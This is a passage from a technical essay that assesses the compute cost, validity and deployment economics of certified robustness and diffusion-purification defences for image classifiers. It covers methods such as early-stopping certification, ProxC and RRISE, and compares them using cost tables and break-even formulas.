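Voráček's second method checks after every copy. For each possible value of $p$, it simulates a gambler who bets on the next vote at odds that would be fair if that value were correct. If the value is correct, the gambler has at most a one in a thousand chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 1,000, so a thousandfold gain rules the value out. This method would certify the unanimous image after about 460 copies.

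Voráček tested both methods on CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, using a version of the first that checks each time the number of copies has grown by 10%. An earlier scheme by Horváth and colleagues has up to four stages, with between 100 and 120,000 copies, and splits the error allowance equally among the stages. The table gives the average number of copies per image, first for a trained network and then for a retrained version of it.

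| Radius | Four fixed stages | Scheduled checks | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,976 / 4,150 | 635 / 2,665 | 531 / 2,206 |
| 1.25 | 3,593 / 2,266 | 2,557 / 1,674 | 2,169 / 1,665 |
| 2.0 | 4,623 / 4,760 | 2,670 / 3,717 | 2,130 / 3,932 |

Voráček's methods use 25 to 190 times fewer copies than the usual 100,000. The two networks differ greatly at a radius of 0.5, probably because the average depends on how many images fall close to the threshold.

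Early stopping saves much less when the defender wants a precise estimate of $p$, and therefore of the largest radius. The betting method needed about 21,000 copies on average to narrow the range for $p$ to a width of 0.03, and about 200,000 to narrow it to 0.01.

Voráček also got a larger certified radius from the same copies. The usual shortcut groups all the other classes together. Bounding the runner-up class separately raised the average certified radius from 0.50 to 0.61 in one test. A randomised version of the confidence bound gives a further small improvement, mainly for images with nearly unanimous votes.

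### Giving easy images fewer copies

A defender who wants a radius for every image can still vary the number of copies from image to image, because extra copies add little to the radius of many images. Seferis and colleagues, among others, exploit this. They classify a small pilot batch, estimate how much radius the image would lose with fewer copies, and set the number accordingly. The guarantee still holds if the final bound uses fresh copies.

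The measured savings are modest. In a CIFAR-10 test in *RRISE*, with a tolerance of about 1% of the radius, this approach used 5,883 copies on average instead of 10,000.

The same comparison lists an early-stopping method at 7,281 copies, but that figure is weak evidence of how many copies Voráček's tests need. The version in *RRISE* stops when more copies would barely increase the radius, then applies an ordinary confidence bound to the votes so far. It therefore doesn't test whether a fixed radius can be certified, and using the votes to choose when to stop can make the ordinary bound invalid.

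### Calculating the vote instead of sampling it

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* replaces the noisy copies with a calculation. It runs the classifier once on the image and computes how the classifier's internal features respond to small changes in the input. It treats the network as linear around the image, so that Gaussian noise in the pixels becomes Gaussian noise in the class scores, and adds some uncertainty about the weights of the last layer. The Laplace bridge formula converts the resulting Gaussian distribution over scores into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of class probabilities. The method draws 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution, counts how often the top class comes first, and puts the result into the usual confidence bound and radius formula.

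Each of these samples is a short list of numbers and needs no pass through the network. On an A100, the time per image fell from 9.8 to 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 10.8 seconds on ImageNet. The largest speed-up was on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small hobbyist computer, where certifying a CIFAR-10 image with a compact network took 1.4 seconds instead of 690.9. One forward pass can't account for most of the 10.8 seconds on ImageNet, so the derivatives and the sampling over 1,000 classes probably take up the rest.

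The confidence bound covers only the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution, not the difference between that distribution and the real network's votes. A theorem in the paper limits only part of this difference, because it compares the Dirichlet distribution with the linear approximation rather than with the network itself. The theorem also applies only when the noise in the class scores is small, and its limit includes a constant that the defender doesn't know.

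The paper's results suggest that the difference can be very large. With a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, ordinary smoothing at σ = 0.5 certified the correct label for 8.4% of images at radius 0, while Laplace-bridged smoothing certified it for 85.4%. Ordinary smoothing used 100,000 copies, which is enough to measure $p$ almost exactly. If both methods used the same network, the calculated bound on $p$ must therefore be wrong for about three quarters of the test images.

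The certificates also cannot apply to the label the new method predicts, because the radius formula requires one fixed function averaged over noise, while the linear approximation changes from image to image. The reported 81.1% at a radius of 0.5 would be extraordinary for a network with no adversarial training, since such networks usually drop close to 0% under attack. Attacking the predicted labels within their certified radii would be a simple way to test the certificates.

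Early stopping achieves much of the same speed-up without this problem. In the same comparison, Voráček's betting method took 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 24.9 on ImageNet. With noise-trained networks, its certified accuracy was within 0.6 points of ordinary smoothing at every radius.

### Training a network to predict the vote

RRISE trains a second network, called a surrogate, to predict the share of votes each class would get across noisy copies of an image. The developer first classifies 10,000 noisy copies of every training image and records these shares. The surrogate starts as a copy of the base classifier, and the developer retrains its last layer to predict the shares from the clean image. After training, one pass through the surrogate replaces 10,000 passes over noisy copies.

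The surrogate's estimate $q$ of the top class's share can be too high, so RRISE subtracts a safety margin $\delta$ and uses the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q-\delta)$. To set the margin, the developer measures how far $q$ exceeds a sampled lower bound on each held-out image, and picks a $\delta$ large enough to cover the gap for a chosen fraction of the images. If new images come from the same distribution, the radius is valid for at least that fraction of them.

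In *RRISE*, certified accuracy at radius 0 was within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary smoothing on four small-image datasets. On CIFAR-10 it was 70.26%, compared with 70.88% for ordinary smoothing. But the main results use an allowed failure rate of 25%, so up to a quarter of the radii could be too large. *RRISE* also uses 25% for ordinary smoothing, where it limits the chance of error for each image separately. The appendix includes results for failure rates down to 1%.

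A more basic weakness is that the guarantee assumes the input comes from the same distribution as the held-out images, and an image optimised to attack the surrogate does not. The guarantee also says that the smoothed classifier's label stays the same throughout the certified radius, but the deployed system returns the surrogate's label. The surrogate is an ordinary network that handles each image in one pass, and the proof doesn't rule out a small perturbation changing its label. RRISE can therefore estimate how robust a smoothed classifier is on clean images, but it doesn't certify a system that runs only the surrogate on attacked ones.

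Preparing RRISE's training data also takes as much computation as certifying every training image, so the method reduces total computation only after roughly as many queries as there are training images. The reported thresholds are about 50,000 queries for CIFAR-10 and 100,000 for Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet.

### ProxC: a cheap test with a limited error rate

ProxC, the method of Zargarbashi and colleagues, keeps the smoothed classifier but replaces most of the certification. It takes a majority vote over 50 noisy copies to choose the label. It then classifies one more noisy copy and approves the label if its score on that copy is above a threshold $\lambda$.

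To set $\lambda$, the defender runs the full smoothing certificate on a few hundred unlabelled images from the expected distribution. The lower-compute test can be wrong only on images that smoothing fails to certify, so the defender picks the lowest $\lambda$ at which the test rarely approves those images.

The approval rate on clean calibration images has to be lower than the final error limit $\alpha$, because an attacker can raise it. The smoothing theorem limits how quickly any average over Gaussian noise can change as the image moves, so it is enough to keep the clean rate below

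$$\alpha_r = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

With $\alpha = 5\%$, $r = 0.14$ and σ = 0.5, this is 2.7%. At $r = 0.5$ it falls to 0.41%, and the defender needs at least 244 calibration images before the test can approve anything.

These are the results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at a radius of 0.14:

| Method | Passes per image | Reduction in passes | Inputs certified | Guarantee |
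|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | 2,000 | – | 70.06% | For each input |
| ProxC, cheap test alone | 51 | 39.2× | 56.11% | On average |
| ProxC, with smoothing as a fallback | 829 | 2.41× | 72.35% | On average |

The fallback version runs the full certificate whenever the quick test rejects an image. It certifies 2.29 percentage points more images than smoothing, which is the share that the quick test approved and smoothing did not. These extra approvals are the ones that might be wrong, so they are not a gain in robustness. The average of 829 passes is correct only if the quick test rejects 39.9% of images. If it approves 56.11%, as listed in the table, it rejects 43.9%, and the average would be about 907 passes.

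A radius of 0.14 is small, and ProxC does worse at larger ones. At 0.5, the low-compute test certified 29.01% of images, compared with 54.65% for smoothing. The fallback version cut the number of passes by a factor of only 1.32. At 0.75, the low-compute test certified no images.

The small radius also makes it easy to certify images with fewer than 2,000 passes. At $r = 0.14$ and σ = 0.5, an image can be certified if $p$ is above 61%, and with Voráček's schedule, 32 unanimous copies are enough to show this. The 54.65% of images that smoothing certifies at a radius of 0.5 have a $p$ above 84%, so they would usually be certified within 128 copies. Early stopping could therefore certify about as many images as the quick test while keeping the full guarantee, using at most about 178 passes per image, including 50 to choose the label. Zargarbashi and colleagues consider early stopping complementary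 to ProxC and leave the combination for future work.

### Pointwise and marginal guarantees

Smoothing's guarantee is pointwise, so the chance of a false certificate is at most 0.1% for every image. ProxC's guarantee is marginal, meaning it limits the error rate averaged over all incoming images. With a 5% limit, the test could be wrong nearly every time on an uncommon kind of image if it is accurate on the rest.

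Suppose 10,000 images arrive in a day, and the low-compute test is vulnerable on 500 of them. An attacker who can alter images in transit finds those 500, perturbs only them, and succeeds every time. The guarantee covers this attacker because it already accounts for the worst allowed perturbation of every image. Leaving the other 9,500 alone gives the attacker no advantage, and wrong approvals stay at 5% of all images.

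Suppose the attacker can also submit images. The attacker searches for photographs on which the low-compute test is vulnerable, perturbs 1,000 of them and submits them. If all of these succeed as well, the test wrongly approves 1,500 of the 11,000 images that arrive, or 13.6%. The guarantee doesn't cover this case, because Zargarbashi and colleagues assume that the attacker has no control over which clean images arrive. An upload form or a login page usually gives the attacker that control.

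An attacker could partly predict which images are approved in error. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.12, smoothing would not certify about 12% of the approved cat and deer images, compared with under 4% of the approved ships. The error rate was also 10% to 11% among images that scored just above the threshold, compared with 0.1% among the top tenth of scores. The defender could set a separate threshold for each class, but this takes more calibration images and error rates would still vary within a class.

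Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using ProxC to audit large datasets, to monitor robustness, or to decide which inputs need the full certificate. An average error rate is a sensible measure for an audit. But when ProxC is used to screen inputs for the full certificate, an attacker who chooses the inputs can still aim for ones that ProxC wrongly approves.

### Adding a diffusion denoiser

The denoiser's computation falls in proportion to the number of copies. At the speed of Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet pipeline on an A100, ProxC's 51 passes would take about 2.4 seconds, while 10,000 copies would take almost eight minutes.

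Zargarbashi and colleagues ran such a test of ProxC on ImageNet at σ = 0.5, using a diffusion denoiser with a large vision transformer. They also tried ProxC-H, which uses 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image to set a less cautious threshold. The table gives the share of images that each method certified.

| Radius | Smoothing, 10,000 copies | ProxC | ProxC-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 79.0% | 58.6% | 63.6% |
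| 0.38 | 73.4% | 47.6% | 56.0% |
| 0.5 | 68.4% | 37.5% | 49.8% |
| 0.75 | 59.8% | None | 38.9% |

Running the full certificates on 400 calibration images takes 4 million copies, or about two days on one A100. ProxC-H adds 8 million copies and more than four days. After about 1,200 images, ProxC-H would have saved as many copies as its calibration used, if the alternative is 10,000 copies per image.

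Voráček's experiments used ordinary classifiers, but the guarantee also holds with a diffusion denoiser. The table gives a rough idea of the saving. At σ = 0.5, the 59.8% of images certified at a radius of 0.75 have a $p$ above 93%, and the 21% not certified at 0.25 have a $p$ below about 69%. Deciding whether to certify these images at a radius of 0.5, which requires a $p$ above 84%, would usually take at most 512 copies. About 80% of images would therefore take 24 seconds or less instead of eight minutes, and images close to the threshold would take longer.

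The same reduction would help DensePure, which makes 400 denoiser calls per copy. With 512 copies, it would certify one ImageNet picture in about 2.7 hours instead of 52. That is still far too slow for everyday use, but it would make larger tests more practical.

The RRISE experiments and the main Laplace-bridged smoothing experiments also used ordinary classifiers. An RRISE surrogate would need no denoiser at inference, but preparing its training data for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images would take about 19 years on one A100. Laplace-bridged smoothing would need derivatives through the denoiser, and its linear approximation would have to be accurate for a network designed to remove large amounts of noise.

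## What deployment costs and who pays

A service that classifies a million images a day handles an average of 11.6 per second. An ordinary classifier needs less than one chip for this. At their published speeds, most diffusion defences would need between a dozen and several thousand chips.

### A million images a day

In mid-October, renting an H100 cost $2.74 an hour according to an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised rate was $3.53 (EconoTimes, 2026: *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*). The older A100 rents for about half the H100's transaction price. Mills (2026), in *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri*, lists it at $1.35 to $1.38 an hour on one marketplace. The table uses $2.74 for the H100 and $1.38 for the A100.

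| What the service runs | Seconds per image | Chips running all day | Price per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 alone, one image at a time | 0.062 | 0.7 | $24 |
| NADD | 1.08 | 12.5 H100s | $820 |
| Smoothing, ImageNet label from 100 copies | 4.7 | 54 A100s | $1,800 |
| DiffPure, 100 steps | 4.13 | 48 H100s | $3,100 |
| Lee and Kim's eight cycles, run once | 46.98 | 544 H100s | $36,000 |
| Certifying CIFAR-10 images, 100,000 copies | 121 | 1,400 A100s | $46,000 |
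| Certifying ImageNet images, 10,000 copies | 469 | 5,400 A100s | $180,000 |

The ResNet-50 time was measured on a V100 but is priced here at the A100 rate, and it overstates the classifier's cost. An A100 processing full batches at a tenth of its rated speed would label all million images in under five minutes, for about ten cents. Lee and Kim's full method repeats the eight cycles ten times and would need about 5,400 H100s.

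At the advertised rate, the H100 prices would be 29% higher. Rental rates were still rising in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The table assumes that images arrive evenly through the day. If the busiest hour brings three times the average traffic, a service that must respond immediately needs about 37 H100s to run NADD in that hour.

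Costs are much lower for small images and a single reverse step. Li and colleagues measured 0.06 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for one-step purification. At that rate, one RTX 3090 gaming card could purify a million images in about 17 hours.

### Batching and waiting

DiffPure's time in the table implies that the H100 was doing about 54 trillion operations a second, roughly 5% of its rated half-precision speed. Carlini and colleagues' batches of 32 ran at about 15% of an A100's rated speed, and Dhariwal and Nichol reached 36% in training. At those rates, DiffPure would need 7 to 18 H100s instead of 48, and the eight cycles would need 45 to 110 instead of 544. If NADD sped up as much, it would need two to five. The certification figures would fall much less because they already assume large batches.

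When images arrive at 11.6 per second, a batch of 32 takes 2.8 seconds to fill, which is longer than NADD takes to purify one image.

Whether a delay matters depends on the use. Nguyen and colleagues name medical imaging and self-driving cars as applications where safety comes first. A hospital can usually wait 47 seconds for a scan result, but a car at 100 km/h travels 30 metres during NADD's 1.08 seconds and 115 metres during DiffPure's 4.13. More chips would do little to shorten the car's delay, because the reverse steps must run one after another. A smoothed classifier could spread its 100 copies over 100 chips and return a result in a fraction of a second. Li and colleagues suggest one-step purification for real-time uses, but their 0.06 seconds is for 32×32-pixel images, which are far smaller than those from a car's camera.

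### Paying per image or per model

Nearly all the money is spent on harmless images. If one image in 10,000 is an attack, NADD purifies 999,900 ordinary images a day to purify 100 attacked ones. The cost per attacked image is about $8, compared with $360 for the eight cycles and $1,800 for ImageNet certification.

The developer pays for adversarial training once per model, however many images the model later handles. If that training adds $100,000 to development costs, the service would spend the same amount on NADD in four months and on the eight cycles in less than three days.

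A purifier has the advantage when a company has many models and little traffic, because one purifier can serve several classifiers. Li and colleagues trained ADBM with one classifier and then used it with a smaller one. Robust accuracy, averaged over three types of attack, was 52.9%, compared with 53.1% when they trained ADBM for the smaller classifier. Developers have to repeat adversarial training for each new model, and Nguyen and colleagues note that new kinds of attack can also force them to retrain. Li and colleagues expect this to become a serious obstacle for very large models.

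### The break-even condition

Let $a$ be the share of images that are attacks, $h$ the harm done by a successful attack, and $s_0$ and $s_1$ the chances that an attack succeeds without and with the defence. The expected harm per image is $a h s_0$ without the defence and $a h s_1$ with it. If the defence adds a cost of $c$ per image, it pays for itself when

$$c < a\,h\,(s_0 - s_1)$$

The following two uses are hypothetical and assume that the defence stops 40% of attacks that would otherwise succeed, which is roughly what DiffPure achieves on CIFAR-10 under Li and colleagues' attack.

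| | Searching a private photo album | Checking identity documents |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images that are attacks | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Harm per successful attack | $1 | $1,000 |
| Attacks per day | 1 | 100 |
| Harm prevented per day | $0.40 | $40,000 |

For the photo album, even NADD costs about 2,000 times as much as the harm it would prevent. The identity service could easily afford NADD or DiffPure, but could barely afford the eight cycles. It couldn't afford to certify every ImageNet-sized picture, even if certification stopped all 100 attacks.

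The purifier has to be compared with the best alternative, which is often an adversarially trained classifier rather than an undefended one. If that alternative stops more attacks than the purifier, $s_0 - s_1$ is negative and the purifier isn't justified, however much harm a successful attack would do.

### Mistakes on harmless images

The condition also leaves out the errors that a defence introduces on harmless images. If it misclassifies an extra share $e$ of them and each mistake costs $m$, the condition becomes

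$$c + (1-a)\,e\,m < a\,h\,(s_0 - s_1)$$

The cost of additional mistakes can be much larger than the cost of the chips. Li and colleagues' undefended CIFAR-10 classifier has 97.02% clean accuracy. ADBM lowers this to 91.9%, and an adversarially trained network of the same architecture reaches 93.25%. On a million clean images a day, ADBM would make about 51,000 more mistakes than the undefended classifier, and the adversarially trained network would make about 38,000 more.

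Suppose the identity service has the same accuracies, each mistake costs $1 of staff time, and every attack on the undefended classifier succeeds, as Li and colleagues found. The table compares the harm each defence prevents with the cost of its mistakes.

| Defence | Harm prevented, ℓ∞ attacks | Harm prevented, ℓ2 attacks | Cost of extra mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADBM, five steps | $47,700 | $63,300 | $51,200 |
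| Adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks | $70,700 | $29,000 | $37,700 |

Each defence is worth having against one type of attack but loses money against the other. Running ADBM would add less than $100 a day in chip costs. For a purifier this fast, raising clean accuracy by one percentage point would be worth far more than eliminating the computation.

Accuracy can fall further on tasks other than classification. Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Classification*, put a one-call diffusion denoiser in front of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model whose features serve many tasks. These are their results on unattacked images for the smallest version of the model:

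| Task and measure | No denoising | Low noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, accuracy | 94.89% | 95.54% | 80.60% |
| Segmentation, overlap with the true regions | 79.26% | 79.03% | 61.30% |
| Image retrieval, average precision | 84.46% | 83.82% | 62.03% |
| Depth estimation, error (lower is better) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.79 |

In one example, high-noise denoising removed a boat from the picture and left the segmentation map empty. The largest version of DINOv2 did no better in relative terms, and its depth error rose by 57%. Belousov and colleagues report losses of 14% to 33% on the other three tasks, but the figures in their table give a maximum of about 27%.

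Low noise did almost no damage but gave poor protection. Classification accuracy was 46.3% under an ordinary PGD attack that ignored the denoiser, and 2.2% under an attack that also applied random transformations to the image. The two noise levels are 0.01 and about 0.4 on the scale where DiffPure uses 0.15 for ImageNet, so the losses at DiffPure's level probably lie in between.

### Whether an expensive attack is a form of protection

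A slow defence is also slow to attack, and some researchers count this as a benefit. Yeh, Yu and Lu make it a design goal in *Test-Time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost* (2025). Their purifier pushes an image past its clean version, in the direction that reduces the classifier's error. It runs two denoising paths, one on the received image and one on a copy with colours taken from a training image. It then combines the results, so an attacker needs gradients through both paths.

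Adding the second path increased purification time on a V100 from 35 to 73 seconds and attack time from 2,504 to 7,517 seconds. The attack therefore took 103 times as long as the defence, up from 72 times. Yeh and colleagues argue that using fewer iterations or less averaging to save time will weaken the attack.

The defender runs the defence on every image, but attackers use compute only on the images they attack. If an attack takes 103 times as much compute as a prediction, attackers as a group use more than the defender only when more than one image in 103 is an attack. Li and colleagues' more thorough attack takes about 12,000 times as much compute as a prediction, which lowers the threshold to about one image in 12,000.

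Adding reverse steps slows the defence but does little to raise the ratio of the attacker's computation to the defender's. Yeh and colleagues estimate this ratio as the number of averaged runs times the base-2 logarithm of the number of reverse steps, or about 133 for 20 runs and 100 steps. Using 200 steps would double the defender's computation but raise the ratio only to 153. With checkpointed gradients, the ratio wouldn't rise at all.

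A single attack is also cheap. Yeh and colleagues report that a PGD attack with averaging takes 22,722 seconds per image on their defence and 3,633 seconds on DiffPure, or $8.71 and $1.39 at the A100 rate. Li and colleagues' full attack on DiffPure would take about 15 hours on an RTX 3090, or $20 at the same rate. These prices support their warning that extra reverse steps won't stop a determined attacker, since $20 won't deter someone who expects to gain $1,000 from a forged document.

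A high attack cost could still discourage abuse such as spam, where each success is worth very little, but a spammer can spread that cost by optimising one image and sending it thousands of times. The defender has to purify every copy. Attackers can also reduce the cost by using a substitute purifier that needs less compute, as Wang, Zheng and colleagues did.

The evidence that the second path adds robustness is weak. Under PGD with averaging, robust accuracy was 53.12%, compared with 46.88% for DiffPure. Both percentages are consistent with a sample of 64 images, in which case the difference would be four images. Under DiffAttack, the defence's robust accuracy was 93.75%, but that attack follows only one of the two paths. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overestimated the defence's robustness because their gradients were approximate.

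### Trying again

If an attacker can resubmit an image to a random defence and each try succeeds with probability $q$, the chance of at least one success in $N$ tries is

$$1-(1-q)^N$$

An attacker with a 5% chance of success per try has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues call this the nag factor, after children who keep asking until a parent gives in (*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, 2023). The attacker only needs to see the labels and does no further computation.

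The formula applies to one image with a fixed chance of failure. Repeated tries on the same image can work against diffusion purifiers, since DiffPure fails on many attacked images in some runs but not in others. They would achieve nothing against a defence with 95% robust accuracy that failed every time on 5% of images and never on the rest.

Lucas and colleagues compared randomised smoothing, which draws new noise for every prediction, with a version that reuses the same noise. Only the version with new noise became less robust with each attempt by the attacker, even when each prediction was decided by a vote over 100 noisy copies of the input.

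Fixing the noise has drawbacks too. A smoothed classifier loses its certificate, because an attacker who knows the noise can optimise against those particular noisy copies. Lucas and colleagues measured DiffPure's robust accuracy at 67% with fixed noise and 88% with random noise, and concluded that most of its robustness came from the denoising. But better attacks have reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to far below both figures, so this test can't show how much robustness a defender would lose by fixing the noise.

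An operator could instead generate the noise from the image and a secret key. An identical image would then always get the same label, though changing one pixel would give the attacker new noise. Where users have accounts, limiting the number of tries is simpler. If each try has a 5% chance of success, an attacker with three tries has a 14% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Defending only suspicious images

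Zargarbashi and colleagues call it wasteful to certify every input when most are clean. An operator could use the idea behind ProxC's fallback to purify images selectively. A detector would send suspicious images to the purifier and the rest straight to the classifier.

If the detector flags 1% of harmless images, the service would purify about 10,000 images a day instead of a million. With NADD, this would take three hours on one H100 and cost about $8, plus the cost of running the detector. The defence would also introduce far fewer mistakes, since 99% of harmless images would skip the purifier.

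An attack that gets past the detector reaches an undefended classifier, where it nearly always succeeds. If the detector misses half of the attacks, a defence that would have stopped 40% of attacks stops only 20%. An attacker who knows about the detector can optimise the attack to evade it too, and past detectors have done badly in such tests. Carlini and Wagner's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) describes attacks that got past ten of them.

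An attacker could also overload the purifier. Sending 100,000 suspicious-looking images would increase its work elevenfold and delay every legitimate image in its queue.

It seems safer to choose which images to purify by what is at stake. A bank could purify the images for large payments and skip those for small ones. An attacker couldn't avoid the defence by changing the pixels, but could still split a large payment into small ones.

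### What a certificate is worth to an operator

Certification is the most expensive item in the fleet table, but Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness doesn't yet amount to security. A certificate doesn't show that the label is correct, so if an attacker has moved an image far enough into the wrong class, the defence will certify the wrong label. They give the extreme example of a classifier that returns the same class with 75% probability for every input, which would be useless even though it would certify every prediction.

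They also warn that certificates can help attackers. An attacker who knows how far away the nearest change of label might be knows where not to search, so they recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. Operators who see the word "guarantee" may drop other security measures, even though the certificate doesn't cover attacks such as rotating the image. They consider the absence of a certificate the only reliable information for an operator.

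The normal use of a certificate, as Zargarbashi and colleagues describe it, answers part of this objection. The defender checks the image as received and trusts the label only if the certified radius covers the largest perturbation the attacker could have made. If it does, the original image would have received the same label, so the attack had no effect. A certified wrong label then means that the classifier was already wrong about the clean image, that the attacker exceeded the radius, or, rarely, that sampling error produced a false certificate. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds against an attacker who stays within the limit.

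Real attackers have no reason to stay within the perturbation budget, and the certified radii are small. A perturbation that uses the whole ℓ∞ budget on ImageNet has an ℓ2 norm about twelve times the radius of 0.5 at which papers usually compare certified accuracy. The image service would pay $180,000 a day for protection against a narrow range of attacks.

### What operators accept in practice

Safety filters on commercial language models offer some evidence of how much overhead companies tolerate. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen prompts and answers for attempts to obtain dangerous information. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues reported that these filters added 23.7% to inference computation. In January 2026, Anthropic put the overhead of a redesigned version at about 1%, which suggests that the company considered even 24% too much. By comparison,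 a single call to ADM adds about 27,400% to the computation of a ResNet-50.

The percentage of compute that purification adds depends heavily on the size of the protected model. Li and colleagues suggest placing their purifier in front of a large model that handles both images and text. A model with 70 billion parameters does about 70 trillion multiply-adds to process 1,000 tokens. One ADM call would add 1.6% to that, and DiffPure's 100 calls would add 160%. One-step purification would therefore add little compute for such a model, although its effect on accuracy would still need testing.

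No diffusion defence against adversarial images appears to be in production, though a company might choose not to announce one. Nguyen and colleagues consider the older purifiers impractical for large-scale use, and Li and colleagues say the same of the diffusion classifier RDC. Both groups present their own faster methods as suitable for deployment, but neither names a service that uses one.
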